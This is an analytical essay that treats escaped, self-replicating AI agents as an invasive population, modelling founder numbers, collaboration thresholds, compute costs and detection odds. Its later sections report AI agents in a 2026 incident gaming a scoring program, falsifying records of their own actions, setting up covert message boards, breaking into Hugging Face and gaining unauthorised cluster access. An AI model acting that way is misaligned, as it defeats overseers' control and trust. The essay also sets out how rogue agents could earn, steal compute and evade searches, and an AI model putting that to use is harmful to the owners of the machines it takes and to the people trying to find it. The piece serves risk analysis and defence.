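*Ecological plasticity and commercial impact of invasive marbled crayfish populations in Madagascar* dates the first introduction there to around 2005. By the time of Maiakovska and colleagues' study, the crayfish occupied 100,000 square kilometres. The researchers estimated that a 9-hectare German lake held about 192,000 crayfish, with a standard error of 67,000. They calculated that this population's genetic variation could have built up in less than four years of exponential growth.

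Not every release of marbled crayfish succeeds. A female can breed alone, but she may die before she does. Maiakovska and colleagues found reports of single animals or groups that appeared in the wild only briefly, and left them out of the study.

In some bark beetles, brothers and sisters mate before they leave home, so a female arrives ready to breed, and her species has long tolerated inbreeding. According to *Bark beetles and pinhole borers (Curculionidae, Scolytinae, Platypodinae) alien to Europe*, 37 of the 50 foreign species established in North America by 2000 bred in this way. The share was 58 per cent among the alien species in Europe, roughly twice that among Europe's bark beetles as a whole. Cassey and colleagues found that founder numbers mattered less for plants than for animals, and suggest that this may be because many successful alien plants can reproduce without sex. Crayfish,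 bark beetles and weeds are therefore a better guide to a new population of AI agents than goats or pythons.

### When identical copies stop together

The formula for chance extinction assumes that copies are lost independently, which is often untrue of software. If a hundred OpenClaw-type agents share one account with a model provider and the company closes it, they all stop together. The same can happen when copies share a payment card, or when they rely on the same flaw in their hosts and a software update removes it. In Zhou and Freeman's simulated outbreak, the devices depended on one server that ran the model directing them.

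Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a common cut-off eventually stops every copy. Extinction is then at least 40 per cent likely, however many copies there are. If the cut-off has nothing to do with the other losses, the full chance is

0.4 + 0.6 × (loss rate ÷ addition rate)^(number of founders).

With the rates of 0.2 and 0.3 from before, this gives:

| Founders | Separate losses only | With a 40% chance of a common cut-off |
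|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 80% |
| 3 | 30% | 58% |
| 10 | 2% | 41% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 40% |

Making more copies does not protect the population from a cut-off that affects them all, since a million copies that need the same account are as exposed as ten. Spreading the copies across unrelated providers reduces the risk. If each provider had a 40 per cent chance of cutting off its customer, using two would lower the chance of losing every provider from 40 to 16 per cent, and using ten would lower it to about 1 in 10,000. Even then, a cut-off ends the population only if no copy can find another model afterwards, and the agent files may survive on their hosts.

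Animals face shared losses too. A fire can kill a whole herd, and Blackburn and colleagues found that large groups of birds failed as well as small ones in unsuitable locations. The usual remedy is to spread the founders over several places. In models that Koontz and colleagues review, this works better as long as Allee effects are weak. Physical distance may do little to protect AI agents, because copies in Canada and India can still depend on one account. Two copies in the same building may share only the electricity supply.

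A population of identical members can still survive. The marbled crayfish spread through many habitats in Madagascar despite lacking genetic variation, which biologists expect to make a species adapt poorly. Uniformity makes it more likely that whatever kills one member will kill the others, but it doesn't make a lethal threat likely to arise.

### How teamwork could bring back a threshold

If a copy needs no mate, the most familiar cause of an Allee effect, difficulty finding one, doesn't apply. Crawley and Tanaka suggest another cause. Breaking into computers is difficult, and a large group that shares its discoveries may succeed more often than a small one. Their model counts the active AI systems that can help add others, either by making new copies or by recruiting existing agents.

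In the independent case, each agent makes its own attempt to add members. The chance that an attempt succeeds is q, a success adds κ agents on average, and the population loses a share μ of its members in the time one attempt takes. For a population of N agents,

change per round = N × (κq − μ).

The population grows on average if q is greater than μ/κ. If each success adds one agent (κ = 1) and the population loses 20 per cent of its members each round (μ = 0.2), it grows when agents succeed more than 20 per cent of the time (q > 0.2). The expected growth rate is the same for five agents as for 5,000, so there is no critical size. A small group can still die out through bad luck, as in the chance-extinction formula.

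In the collaborative case, all N agents work on one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success lets every agent add κ others, so

change per round = N × (κp(N) − μ).

The threshold comes from the way p(N) rises with N. Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions. Searching one level deeper always resolves the same fraction of the cases that remain unsolved, but it multiplies the number of paths that the agents have to explore. Twice as many agents can explore twice as many paths, which takes the search only a little deeper. The result is

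p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N ÷ N₀)^(−β),

where N₀ is the size of a group that somebody has tested, p₀ is that group's success rate, and β measures how much the agents gain from collaboration. The population breaks even when p(N) equals μ/κ, which gives

critical size = N₀ × ((1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β).

In one example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10 per cent. They need 20 per cent to break even, so the group shrinks and the test looks reassuring. With β at 0.035, doubling the group lowers its failure rate by only about 2.4 per cent of its previous value, but the success rate, p(N), still reaches 20 per cent at about 463 agents. If each success adds one agent per member, a group of 1,000 agents, individually no more capable than the 16 tested, would gain about 221 agents a round on average and lose 200.

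This is a strong Allee effect. As with thinly spread mammals, if enough members were removed to bring the population below the threshold, it would keep shrinking. The threshold is lower for a more capable model, because each agent needs fewer partners. With the same β and break-even rate, the threshold is about 136 agents if a single agent succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and about six if it succeeds 15 per cent of the time. At 20 per cent, there is no threshold.

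### What the threshold depends on

Small changes in β change the threshold a lot, as do different assumptions about pooled work. The first four rows of the table come from Crawley and Tanaka. The last two come from applying their formula to the lowest and highest β they estimated from OpenAI's tests of agents on a software-exploitation benchmark.

| Version of the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
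| Useful work grows in proportion to the number of agents | 463 |
| Useful work grows more slowly than the number of agents | 1,714 |
| Useful work levels off in groups of a few thousand | 550 |
| Crowding reduces useful work above 1,500 agents | 761, but groups above 2,610 also shrink |
| β of 0.025 instead of 0.035 | About 1,780 |
| β of 0.069 instead of 0.035 | About 88 |

If useful work levels off and β is below about 0.026, no group of any size grows.

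The model also assumes that the same share of agents is lost in each round. In practice, 1,000 agents may attract more attention than 16, and a loss rate that rises with numbers would raise the threshold or make growth impossible. The model leaves out shortages of computing power and stolen passwords, which would eventually limit a real population.

The assumption that success helps every agent is just as important. Crawley and Tanaka have in mind a shared barrier, such as getting access to a large system. Once the group is past it, each agent can set up others in parallel. If a joint success instead opened one server with room for 20 new agents, a group of 1,000 would gain no more than a group of 16. The number of new agents per existing agent would then fall as the group grew, and teamwork would create no threshold of this kind.

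Agents that make a joint attempt also succeed or fail together, and the equation for average growth doesn't show how this affects a typical group. Suppose a group loses 20 per cent of its members every round, and a success adds as many agents as it had at the start of the round. At the critical size of 463, one attempt in five succeeds. Four failures and one success multiply the population by 0.8 four times and by 1.8 once, which leaves 74 per cent of it. The average stays level only because a few lucky groups become very large. For a typical group to maintain its size, the success rate would have to be about 27.5 per cent, which on the same curve requires roughly 7,800 agents. The gap between these two group sizes is much smaller if each success adds only a few per cent to the group.

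### Do large groups of agents pool their work?

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, tested how much extra agents help on a task unrelated to replication. They gave groups of agents six hours to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, without internet access. The agents had no leader, so they chose their own work, exchanged messages and merged their results. One agent's program passed 34 per cent of the tests, 128 agents' passed 51 per cent, and 1,024 agents' passed 55 per cent. Most of the gain came from the first 127 extra agents.

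If the share of tests passed behaved like a probability of success, this would correspond to a β of about 0.06. The average over five such programs, with up to 128 agents, would give about 0.03. Crawley and Tanaka's 0.035 is therefore a reasonable guess for some kinds of work, though building software with official tools is very different from taking over guarded computers. Zhan and colleagues also gave their agents a shared file store and a message service. A rogue group would have to set up its own, and anyone who shut down those services could break up the collaboration without deleting any agents.

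Identical agents may also waste effort by having the same ideas. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that agents with the same assigned persona reasoned more and more alike as their number rose, so later ones contributed little new. Groups with varied personas did better. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, and finds that performance falls when the form of coordination doesn't suit the task. Ten thousand copies may therefore do much less than ten thousand times the useful work of one.

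Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that current systems are near a threshold. The public results they found for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks cover only three group sizes, the largest being 16 agents. Their curve fits these points, but so would many others that give very different predictions for 1,000 agents. Companies already run much larger groups on other work. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, and its agents worked together in the Hugging Face break-in. If a group of about 10,000 agents escaped control, it would not begin as a small founding population.

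To look for a threshold, experimenters would need to run groups of the same agents at many sizes on a closed network, with defenders who try to remove them. Crawley and Tanaka call this "ecological red teaming", and propose that laboratories increase the number of agents they deploy only gradually as the results come in. At every group size, the experimenters would have to measure how often the agents succeed in adding working members, how many members each success adds, and how many the defenders remove, because the model only assumes that the last two stay constant per agent. If small groups shrank while large groups of the same agents grew against the same defenders, that would indicate a threshold.

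## What takes the place of food and territory?

An animal has to keep eating to stay alive, so the food in an area limits how many animals can live there. A stored copy of an AI agent has no such metabolic limit, but a running agent needs processors, memory and electricity. It has them only while somebody pays for them or fails to notice that it is using them.

### How food limits animal numbers

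Large animals need more food than small ones, but less than their size suggests. The physiologist Max Kleiber compared species from rats to steers in *Body Size and Metabolism* (1932) and found that resting energy use rises with body mass to roughly the power of 3/4. For mammals, the rule is approximately

energy per day (kilocalories) = 70 × (body mass in kilograms)^0.75.

By this rule, a 30-gram mouse needs about 5 kilocalories a day at rest and a 600-kilogram cow about 8,500. The cow weighs 20,000 times as much as the mouse but uses only about 1,700 times as much energy. Biologists still argue about whether the exponent is closer to 3/4 or 2/3, but either way an animal must keep eating to survive. A mouse without food dies within days, and even a python, which can go for months between meals, eventually starves.

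These needs link body size to population density. John Damuth found in *Population density and body size in mammals* (1981) that the number of plant-eating mammals per square kilometre falls with body mass to about the power of −3/4. The two exponents cancel out, so a species of small animals and a species of large ones take roughly the same amount of energy from the same area. James Brown and colleagues combined such findings in *Toward a metabolic theory of ecology* (2004), where carrying capacity depends on the supply of resources and on how much each animal uses. In its simplest form,

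K = food supply ÷ food that each animal needs.

Suppose an island can feed 1,000 goats that weigh 50 kilograms each. By Kleiber's rule, a 2-kilogram rabbit needs about one-eleventh as much food as one of these goats, so the same plants could feed about 11,000 rabbits.

Territory can stop a population from growing before any animal starves. Wolf packs and many songbirds defend territories, and an animal without one usually doesn't breed. When an owner dies, one of these non-breeding animals often takes over its territory, so the number of territories determines how many animals breed.

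*Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly divides the world's available computing power by the amount one artificial general intelligence needs, which gives an estimate of how many the world could run. The formula also works for rogue agents, but while a goat's appetite barely changes over centuries, better software can halve the computing power an agent needs within months.

### Stored copies and buried seeds

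A stored copy of an agent resembles a seed more than an animal. Some moth mullein seeds that the botanist William Beal buried in Michigan in 1879 still germinated in 2021. Brine shrimp cysts are even more like a file on a disk. James Clegg reported in 1997 that the embryos inside them had survived four years without oxygen and with no metabolism that he could detect.

Storage is cheap. Amazon's standard online storage has long cost about 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, so keeping 1 terabyte, enough for the weights of a very large model, costs about $276 a year. Its cheapest archive, which can take half a day to return a file, costs about $12 a year for the same terabyte. The 50 kilobytes of text that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another cost about a thousandth of a cent a year at the standard rate. An agent that uses an open-weight model doesn't need to store the weights at all,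 because public websites already host them.

Unlike a seed, which sprouts when it gets warmth and water, a stored copy of an agent can't start itself. A person, another agent or a scheduled job on a running machine has to launch it. Stored copies therefore don't add to a population's growth until something else provides a machine to run them and launches them. They make shortages less destructive, because an agent that stops when its money runs out can be restarted if the money returns.

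### What an agent has to earn

The cost of running an agent can be measured. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), from the Belgian chip technology research centre imec, reports a test of 64 programming tasks on several models and machines. One of the models, GLM-5.2, had directed the worm in Anthropic's simulated outbreak. In imec's test it ran on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 graphics processors, and about 16 agents at a time used up the machine's capacity. The 64 tasks took 101 minutes and cost $71.23 in rent, or $1.11 each. The machine therefore cost about $42 an hour, or $2.64 an hour for each agent.

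Renting the machine may now cost much more. imec's July figure amounts to $5.29 an hour per processor, while EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for 28 November. The two figures come from different price lists, so some of the gap may not reflect a real increase.

The table also includes Qwen3.6-35B, a small model run on a single older processor, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which left too little room on the B200 machine, so imec ran it on eight newer B300 processors. According to EconoTimes, these cost $10.85 an hour each.

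| Model and date of rental price | Rent per hour | Agents at once | Rent per agent per day | Tasks solved | Rent per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, July | $3.47 | 32 | $2.60 | 37% | 7 cents |
| GLM-5.2, July | $42 | 16 | $63 | 63% | $1.76 |
| GLM-5.2, late November | $76 | 16 | $114 | 63% | $3.16 |
| Kimi K3, late November | $87 | 16 | $130 | 86% | About $4 |

Kimi K3's success rate may be inflated, because its training data may have included the tasks. Even so, the best model in the table costs 50 times as much per agent as the smallest. Renting the B200 machine for a day at the November price costs as much as storing a terabyte for more than six years.

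Rent also puts small groups at a disadvantage. A lone agent that rents the B200 machine to run its own copy of GLM-5.2 must pay the full $1,828 a day, while 16 agents sharing it pay $114 each. This is an Allee effect, though it comes from the size of the machine rather than a shortage of mates.

A customer who buys answers from a model provider pays nothing for the model while the agent waits. A rented machine costs money even when idle, much as a resting animal still uses energy. Buying answers was also cheaper in imec's test. DeepSeek charged $2.13 to run all 64 tasks on its V4-Flash model, which solved about 42 per cent of them, while renting a machine to do the same work cost $7.19.

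These costs could fall a long way without new hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200* (2026) reports that a tuned system running a closely related model produced 2,792 tokens a second on each B200, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second. At that rate, eight processors could serve nearly 450 users for about $4 a day each. That is a best case, because each user sent a single request, while coding agents work through long tasks and keep adding to the text that the model has to process. Still, the gap between 16 and 450 users means that a model's size doesn't fix what it costs to run, so agents have no counterpart to Kleiber's rule.

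An agent that earns only enough to cover its rent can keep running but can't pay for a copy. Suppose rent is $100 a day and an agent saves $700, a week's rent, before it starts a copy. Saving that much takes 70 days if it earns $110 a day and seven days if it earns $200. If every copy does the same, the population doubles every ten weeks in the first case and every week in the second.

Income per agent falls as more agents compete for the same work. Suppose buyers spend $1 million a day on work that rogue agents can get, and each agent costs $100 a day to run. With 5,000 agents, each earns $200 a day and has $100 left after costs. With 9,000, each has about $11 left. At 10,000 there is no profit, and growth stops. The carrying capacity is the daily income available divided by the daily cost of an agent, which is the goat formula with income in place of grass.

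### Can an agent earn its keep?

In *AI Replication* (2024), the security researcher Chris Rohlf lists freelance writing, software development, surveys and bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws, as ways an AI could earn money. Rohlf argues that for a machine, "pennies for each transaction may be enough". On imec's figures, pennies might support the small Qwen model but would be far too little for GLM-5.2. Rohlf also suggests that one bounty of tens of thousands of dollars could pay for several months of computing. At $10,000, a bounty would cover the rent of the Qwen machine for about four months, but of the B200 machine for only five and a half days.

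*Personality Self-Replicators* expects agents to compete well on tasks they can do, because they can work for much less than a human. But a rogue agent also competes with ordinary AI agents. A customer who can have GLM-5.2 do a task for a dollar or two has little reason to pay a stranger much more for work by the same model. Where buyers can easily run the model themselves, the price of such work should fall towards the cost of running it, leaving little profit to spend on copies. A rogue agent would need something its competitors lack, such as a willingness to break the law.

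*Personality Self-Replicators* reports that agents have tried to make money through prediction markets, gig work, job applications and launching their own cryptocurrencies. Many attempts fail, and some succeed. The successes are hard to judge because of hype, since some people sell guides to making money with OpenClaw.

In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month in 2025 and lost money. It sold some goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. The shop did much better in a later phase, with newer models and better tools.

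Open-weight models can already do some of the work that companies pay programmers for. On imec's tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from Anthropic. It is less certain that a rogue agent could earn more from selling such work than it spends.

Crime pays better than freelance writing. Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, enough to rent the B200 machine for more than seven years at the late-November price. An agent with that income would resemble a python that eats a deer and then fasts for months. But unlike freelance writing, extortion attracts the police and security researchers, as Rohlf points out.

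Some agents may not need to earn anything, because people may pay their bills out of conviction or curiosity, much as people feed colonies of stray cats. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions a young entrepreneur who likes the idea of creating and releasing self-replicating agents.

### Living on other people's machines

An agent that breaks into a machine gets free computing power until the owner notices. Criminals have done this for years through cryptojacking, using other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (2019), Sergio Pastrana and Guillermo Suarez-Tangil analysed about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019 and traced payments to the criminals' accounts. They linked more than 4 per cent of all Monero, a currency popular with such criminals, to illicit mining, and found that some operations had earned millions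 of dollars.

Cryptojackers, who mine cryptocurrency on hijacked computers, can profit even when the mining earns less than it would cost to rent the machines. The security company Sysdig estimated in its *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* that one group cost its victims $53 for every dollar it mined. An agent that earned two cents for each dollar of computing would soon go bankrupt on rented machines but could keep running on stolen ones. Evidence that agents can't earn enough to pay for their computing therefore doesn't rule out a population that steals it.

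The size of such a population depends on how quickly it finds machines and how long it keeps them:

machines held = machines taken per day × average number of days before the owner recovers each one.

If agents take ten machines a day and keep each for 20 days, they hold about 200. If owners retake each machine after five days instead, the agents hold about 50. The security company Mandiant put the median time between a break-in and its discovery at 11 days in 2024, in the cases it investigated. An AI agent could take longer to detect because it may disguise itself, or less time because it makes heavy use of the processor.

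Agents could probably use fewer machines than the precedent of criminal cryptocurrency mining suggests. Mining divides into small, independent jobs, so criminals can use almost any computer. A large model needs hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory close together, or it runs as slowly as the one Anthropic's researchers spread across TV boxes. Suitable machines are much rarer, and an intruder that takes over one with eight B200s uses capacity worth about $1,800 a day, which gives the owner good reason to look for it.

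An agent may also misuse hardware it can already access. In *Let It Flow* (2025), a team linked to Alibaba reports that an agent called ROME diverted graphics processors to cryptocurrency mining during training without being told to. The team began investigating after firewall alerts. An agent without its own copy of a model's weights can instead steal access to a model. In *LLMjacking* (2024), Sysdig described criminals using stolen cloud logins to do this and calculated that a victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day.

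### Why the limit keeps moving

The cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

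The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. The rate also varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year for games to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower overall rate of 5- to 10-fold a year. If the 13-fold rate applied to an agent as capable as one running GLM-5.2, its cost would fall from $114 a day to about $9 within a year.

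Two readers commenting on Roodman and Bye's article give reasons to expect less. One, who signs as Mira, argues that the cost of finished work includes retries and human checking, which get cheaper much more slowly than the model does. This applies especially to an anonymous agent, whose customers have little reason to trust it. The other, Nils Lehr, suggests that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy. A rogue agent with a paid account would also benefit from the subsidy, but only while it lasts.

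Even a real 13-fold fall in costs would not allow 13 times as many agents to support themselves through honest work. Other people's agents would become cheaper to run too, which would push down the price of the work. Income from theft or donations isn't tied to the cost of computing in this way, so cheaper models would let the same sum support many more agents.

The supply of hardware is also growing. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents with today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion with the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. The estimate is based on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory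 inside AI chips, because its scarcity limits chip production.

Rogue agents would have to compete for that hardware, but they would need very little of it. One ten-thousandth of the capacity for the cheaper model would run 190,000 agents, nearly twice as many as the Rogue Replication scenario forecast for November 2026. The scarcity of memory chips is therefore unlikely to leave such a population without enough hardware, though it could still stop one by keeping rental prices high.

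Paying customers also push up rents. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But prices can also fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers in late November, and the B300 became 5.7 per cent cheaper in the same week that the B200 became 4.7 per cent more expensive. A few unsold servers could run a great many agents, even though they would matter little to a large AI company.

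Better open-weight models change which agents can survive without a provider's permission. In July, imec put open-weight models a couple of months behind the leading closed ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) puts the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity, which an agent would need to take over other computers. An agent with its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't depend on an account that a company can close. But it needs a much larger machine, and few of the computers it might break into could run a model as large as Kimi K3.

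### In what sense is there still a carrying capacity?

"No metabolic limits" is accurate for a stored copy and wrong for a running one. At any given time, there is a maximum number of rogue agents that the available resources can keep running:

K = agents that their own income can support + agents on stolen machines + agents that other people pay for.

This limit isn't tied to one place. An island's plants feed only the animals on the island, whereas an agent in Finland can earn money in Canada and rent a machine in India. The limit also changes with rents, software and security, so a manager couldn't measure it once and rely on the result for years.

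Agents can also adjust their needs far more than most animals can. Rohlf observes that an agent would know exactly when its resources will run out and could accept less accurate results to make them last longer. It might switch to a smaller model or run only an hour a day. Hummingbirds do something similar when they let their bodies cool at night to save energy, but they can't cut their needs to a fiftieth. An agent's knowledge of its resources is less exact than Rohlf suggests, because it can predict when a prepaid account will run out but not when the owner of a stolen machine might wipe it.

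Too many animals can also destroy their own food supply. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (Klein, 1968) reports that the herd reached about 6,000 in 1963, stripped the lichen it depended on in winter, and had fallen to 42 by 1966. Agents that rent processors don't deplete their supply this way, because using a processor today doesn't reduce the computing available tomorrow. Agents that live by crime can deplete their resources, much as the reindeer did, because each break-in may prompt owners to repair the flaw that allowed it, and each scam may make the next victim harder to fool.

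## What changes when the target can plan and hide?

Pest controllers can't remove an animal until they find it. Some animals learn to avoid traps, and others lie still under cover. An AI agent might also read about a removal campaign before it begins and warn every other copy at once. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July 2026, although they were trying to trick a scoring system rather than evade people searching for them.

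### What traps and poison teach rats

Rats like to explore new places but are wary of new objects and food. *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment* describes how a rat stretches its neck towards unfamiliar food, sniffs it, takes a small sample and moves away. If the rat doesn't fall ill, it eats more next time. If a food makes a rat ill within about six hours, the rat learns to avoid it, which often defeats ordinary pest control, according to *The Norway rat, from an obnoxious pest to a laboratory pet*. Pest controllers get round this with anticoagulant poisons, which take days to cause symptoms, so the rat doesn't connect its illness with the bait.

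Nobody fully understands why some rats avoid traps. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* mentions a team that needed 18 weeks to catch one rat on a small island, even though it wore a radio collar.

Trapping can make a population harder to trap even if no animal learns anything, because the boldest animals die first. Suppose 90 of 100 rats have a 30 per cent chance of entering a trap each night, while the other ten are shy and have a 3 per cent chance. After ten nights about ten rats remain, and about seven of them are shy. *Optimising Control Device Luring Strategies for Invasive Predator Control* warns that once catches level off, more rounds of standard trapping achieve very little.

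Camouflage is a slower defence, since it evolves over many generations. It works even if the animal has no idea that anyone is looking.

All these defences depend on something that has already happened to the animal or its ancestors. A rat has to encounter the bait before it can learn from it, and a rat that dies in a trap can't describe the trap to the others. Before the first search began, an agent with internet access could read a published plan for finding rogue agents. It could then write down what it learned, and other copies could read the note within seconds. It is less certain that current agents would use such information well.

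### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on an isolated virtual computer. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of them left a request for help in a shared store of software packages, where other agents found it.

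METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that had used this message board by 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face. Most of them were apparently trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI model classified these motives, and METR didn't have time to check the results closely.

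The agents had also read the research paper that describes ExploitGym. They worked out how to produce the correct flags within hours, but the paper led them to expect a check on how they had obtained the flags, and they spent days looking for ways around it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the agents could have simply submitted their flags. Agents can evidently prepare for a defence they have only read about, and can waste days on one that doesn't exist. This suggests that defenders could delay agents by publishing descriptions of fake defences, a kind of decoy that wouldn't work on animals such as rats.

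The message board let agents learn from each other's failures. One agent tried a risky experiment on its own virtual computer and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded the damage was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test. Some agents took such risks deliberately because they had little working time left or believed they had already failed. They gave up their remaining chance of success to get information for the others.

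Successes spread quickly too. Early on 11 July one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. By late afternoon the attack accounted for most of the traffic on the board. Of the 533 agents that had already been using the board for several hours, over 90 per cent had joined in.

Wiping an earlier message board had not stopped this behaviour. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and OpenAI's security staff erased the notes in early July when they rebuilt the package store after a break-in. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents set up a new board the next day using a different method. OpenAI points out that these agents used a model trained while the earlier board existed. The model may therefore have kept a tendency to look for such a channel after the messages were gone.

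The agents were much worse at predicting what would happen to them. They tried to forecast when their virtual computers would reset, but drew confident conclusions from little data and were unprepared for the largest waves of resets. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably ended them, but doesn't know what it was. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, some decided to wait for access to return. Others turned to OpenAI's own systems, where agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July.

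METR found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but usually only the check immediately in front of them. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, the agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. All the cases METR found were in small tests, where the agent was trying to fool the scoring program. METR relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, so it may have missed subtler attempts.

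OpenAI had launched these agents, paid for them and supplied the machines, so they were not an independent population. Until the last few days, nobody was trying to remove them. The incident is good evidence that copies can share a strategy within hours, but it didn't test whether they could survive a hunt. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that another group of OpenAI's agents used a public wiki as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, and outside defenders can't look for a pattern of behaviour they haven't been told about.

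An agent that can plan may still plan badly. A lone agent might keep using a hiding place after defenders have learned to check it. A large group could partly make up for bad planning by trying many approaches at once, much as OpenAI's agents divided their work on the scoring program among hundreds of copies.

### How do searchers know that nothing is left?

A search team can't observe that a population has gone. It can only work out how likely it would have been to find a survivor. If each search has a chance p of finding a particular individual, and the searches are independent, then

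chance of missing it in n searches = (1 − p)^n.

With p at 0.3, ten searches miss the individual only 3 per cent of the time. The formula assumes that p stays the same. Suppose instead that the target notices the first search and changes its behaviour, so that p falls to 0.03. The chance that all ten searches miss it is then

0.7 × 0.97^9 = 0.53.

The searchers would think they had a 97 per cent chance of finding the target if it was there, but the true chance would be 47 per cent. To reach 97 per cent, they would need about 105 more searches after the first, instead of nine.

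Biologists faced the same problem on Rota, a Pacific island without snakes, after a trap near the seaport caught a young brown treesnake in 2014. The species had already wiped out most of the native forest birds on nearby Guam, where its population grew from ten snakes at most. Yackel Adams, Lardner and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response*, calculated how much searching it would take to conclude that the young snake had come alone.

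Yackel Adams and colleagues could estimate p, the chance that one standard search finds a given snake, because researchers on Guam had fenced off five hectares of forest and counted every snake inside. There, a standard search of about 6 kilometres on foot had a 7 per cent chance of finding any given snake. They halved this figure for Rota because snakes there had plenty of prey and would probably move around less. If a search effort would find λ snakes on average, the chance of finding none is e^(−λ). The team on Rota searched 639 kilometres and found no further snakes.

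| Snakes living in the searched area | Expected finds (λ) | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One per 4 hectares | 4.6 | 99% |
| One per 10 hectares | 1.8 | 84% |
| One per 20 hectares | 0.9 | 60% |
| One per 100 hectares | 0.2 | 17% |

The search made a dense population very unlikely, but it could easily have missed a few scattered snakes.

Searchers could measure p for rogue agents in a similar way, by running harmless test agents on their own network and counting how many they find. The result would be reliable only if rogue agents behaved like the test agents. The snakes on Rota couldn't learn about the survey method and adjust to it, but an agent might. If it then told its other copies, p could fall for the whole population at once. But if every copy hides in the same way, a method that finds one may find them all, whereas the shy rats in the earlier example survived because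 they differed from the bold ones.

### Hard to find without trying

Burmese pythons can grow to 5 or 6 metres, yet a search in Florida has only about a 1 to 5 per cent chance of finding a python that is there. *Prioritizing removals of a highly cryptic invasive species using machine learning* attributes this to how they hunt, since they ambush their prey, spend 86 per cent of their time at rest and often lie underwater. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a particular snake takes 59 searches if each has a 5 per cent chance of success, and 299 if each has a 1 per cent chance.

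The snakes can go unnoticed without knowing that anyone is after them. In Malaysia, researchers looked for a related species, the reticulated python, in a protected area where nobody hunted it. They searched 2,427 kilometres of riverbank by boat and found 83 snakes, according to *Efficacy of field-based surveys for detecting and assessing demographics of giant snakes*. They saw none at a quarter of the sites, although pythons almost certainly lived at all of them. Searchers could also miss an AI agent that had no plan to hide if it did nothing that stood out.

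Biologists can sometimes find an animal's traces when they can't find the animal. Pythons shed DNA into the water, and *A review of applications of environmental DNA for reptile conservation and management* reports that water samples revealed pythons north of their known range. An agent leaves traces too, such as network traffic and bills. But while biologists can tell python DNA from the DNA of anything else in the swamp, an agent's traffic may look just like that of a legitimate program that uses the same model.

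### Judas goats and false friends

Hunters can also use an animal's need for company. They catch a goat, fit it with a radio collar and release it. This "Judas" goat seeks out other goats, and the hunters follow the signal and shoot its companions.

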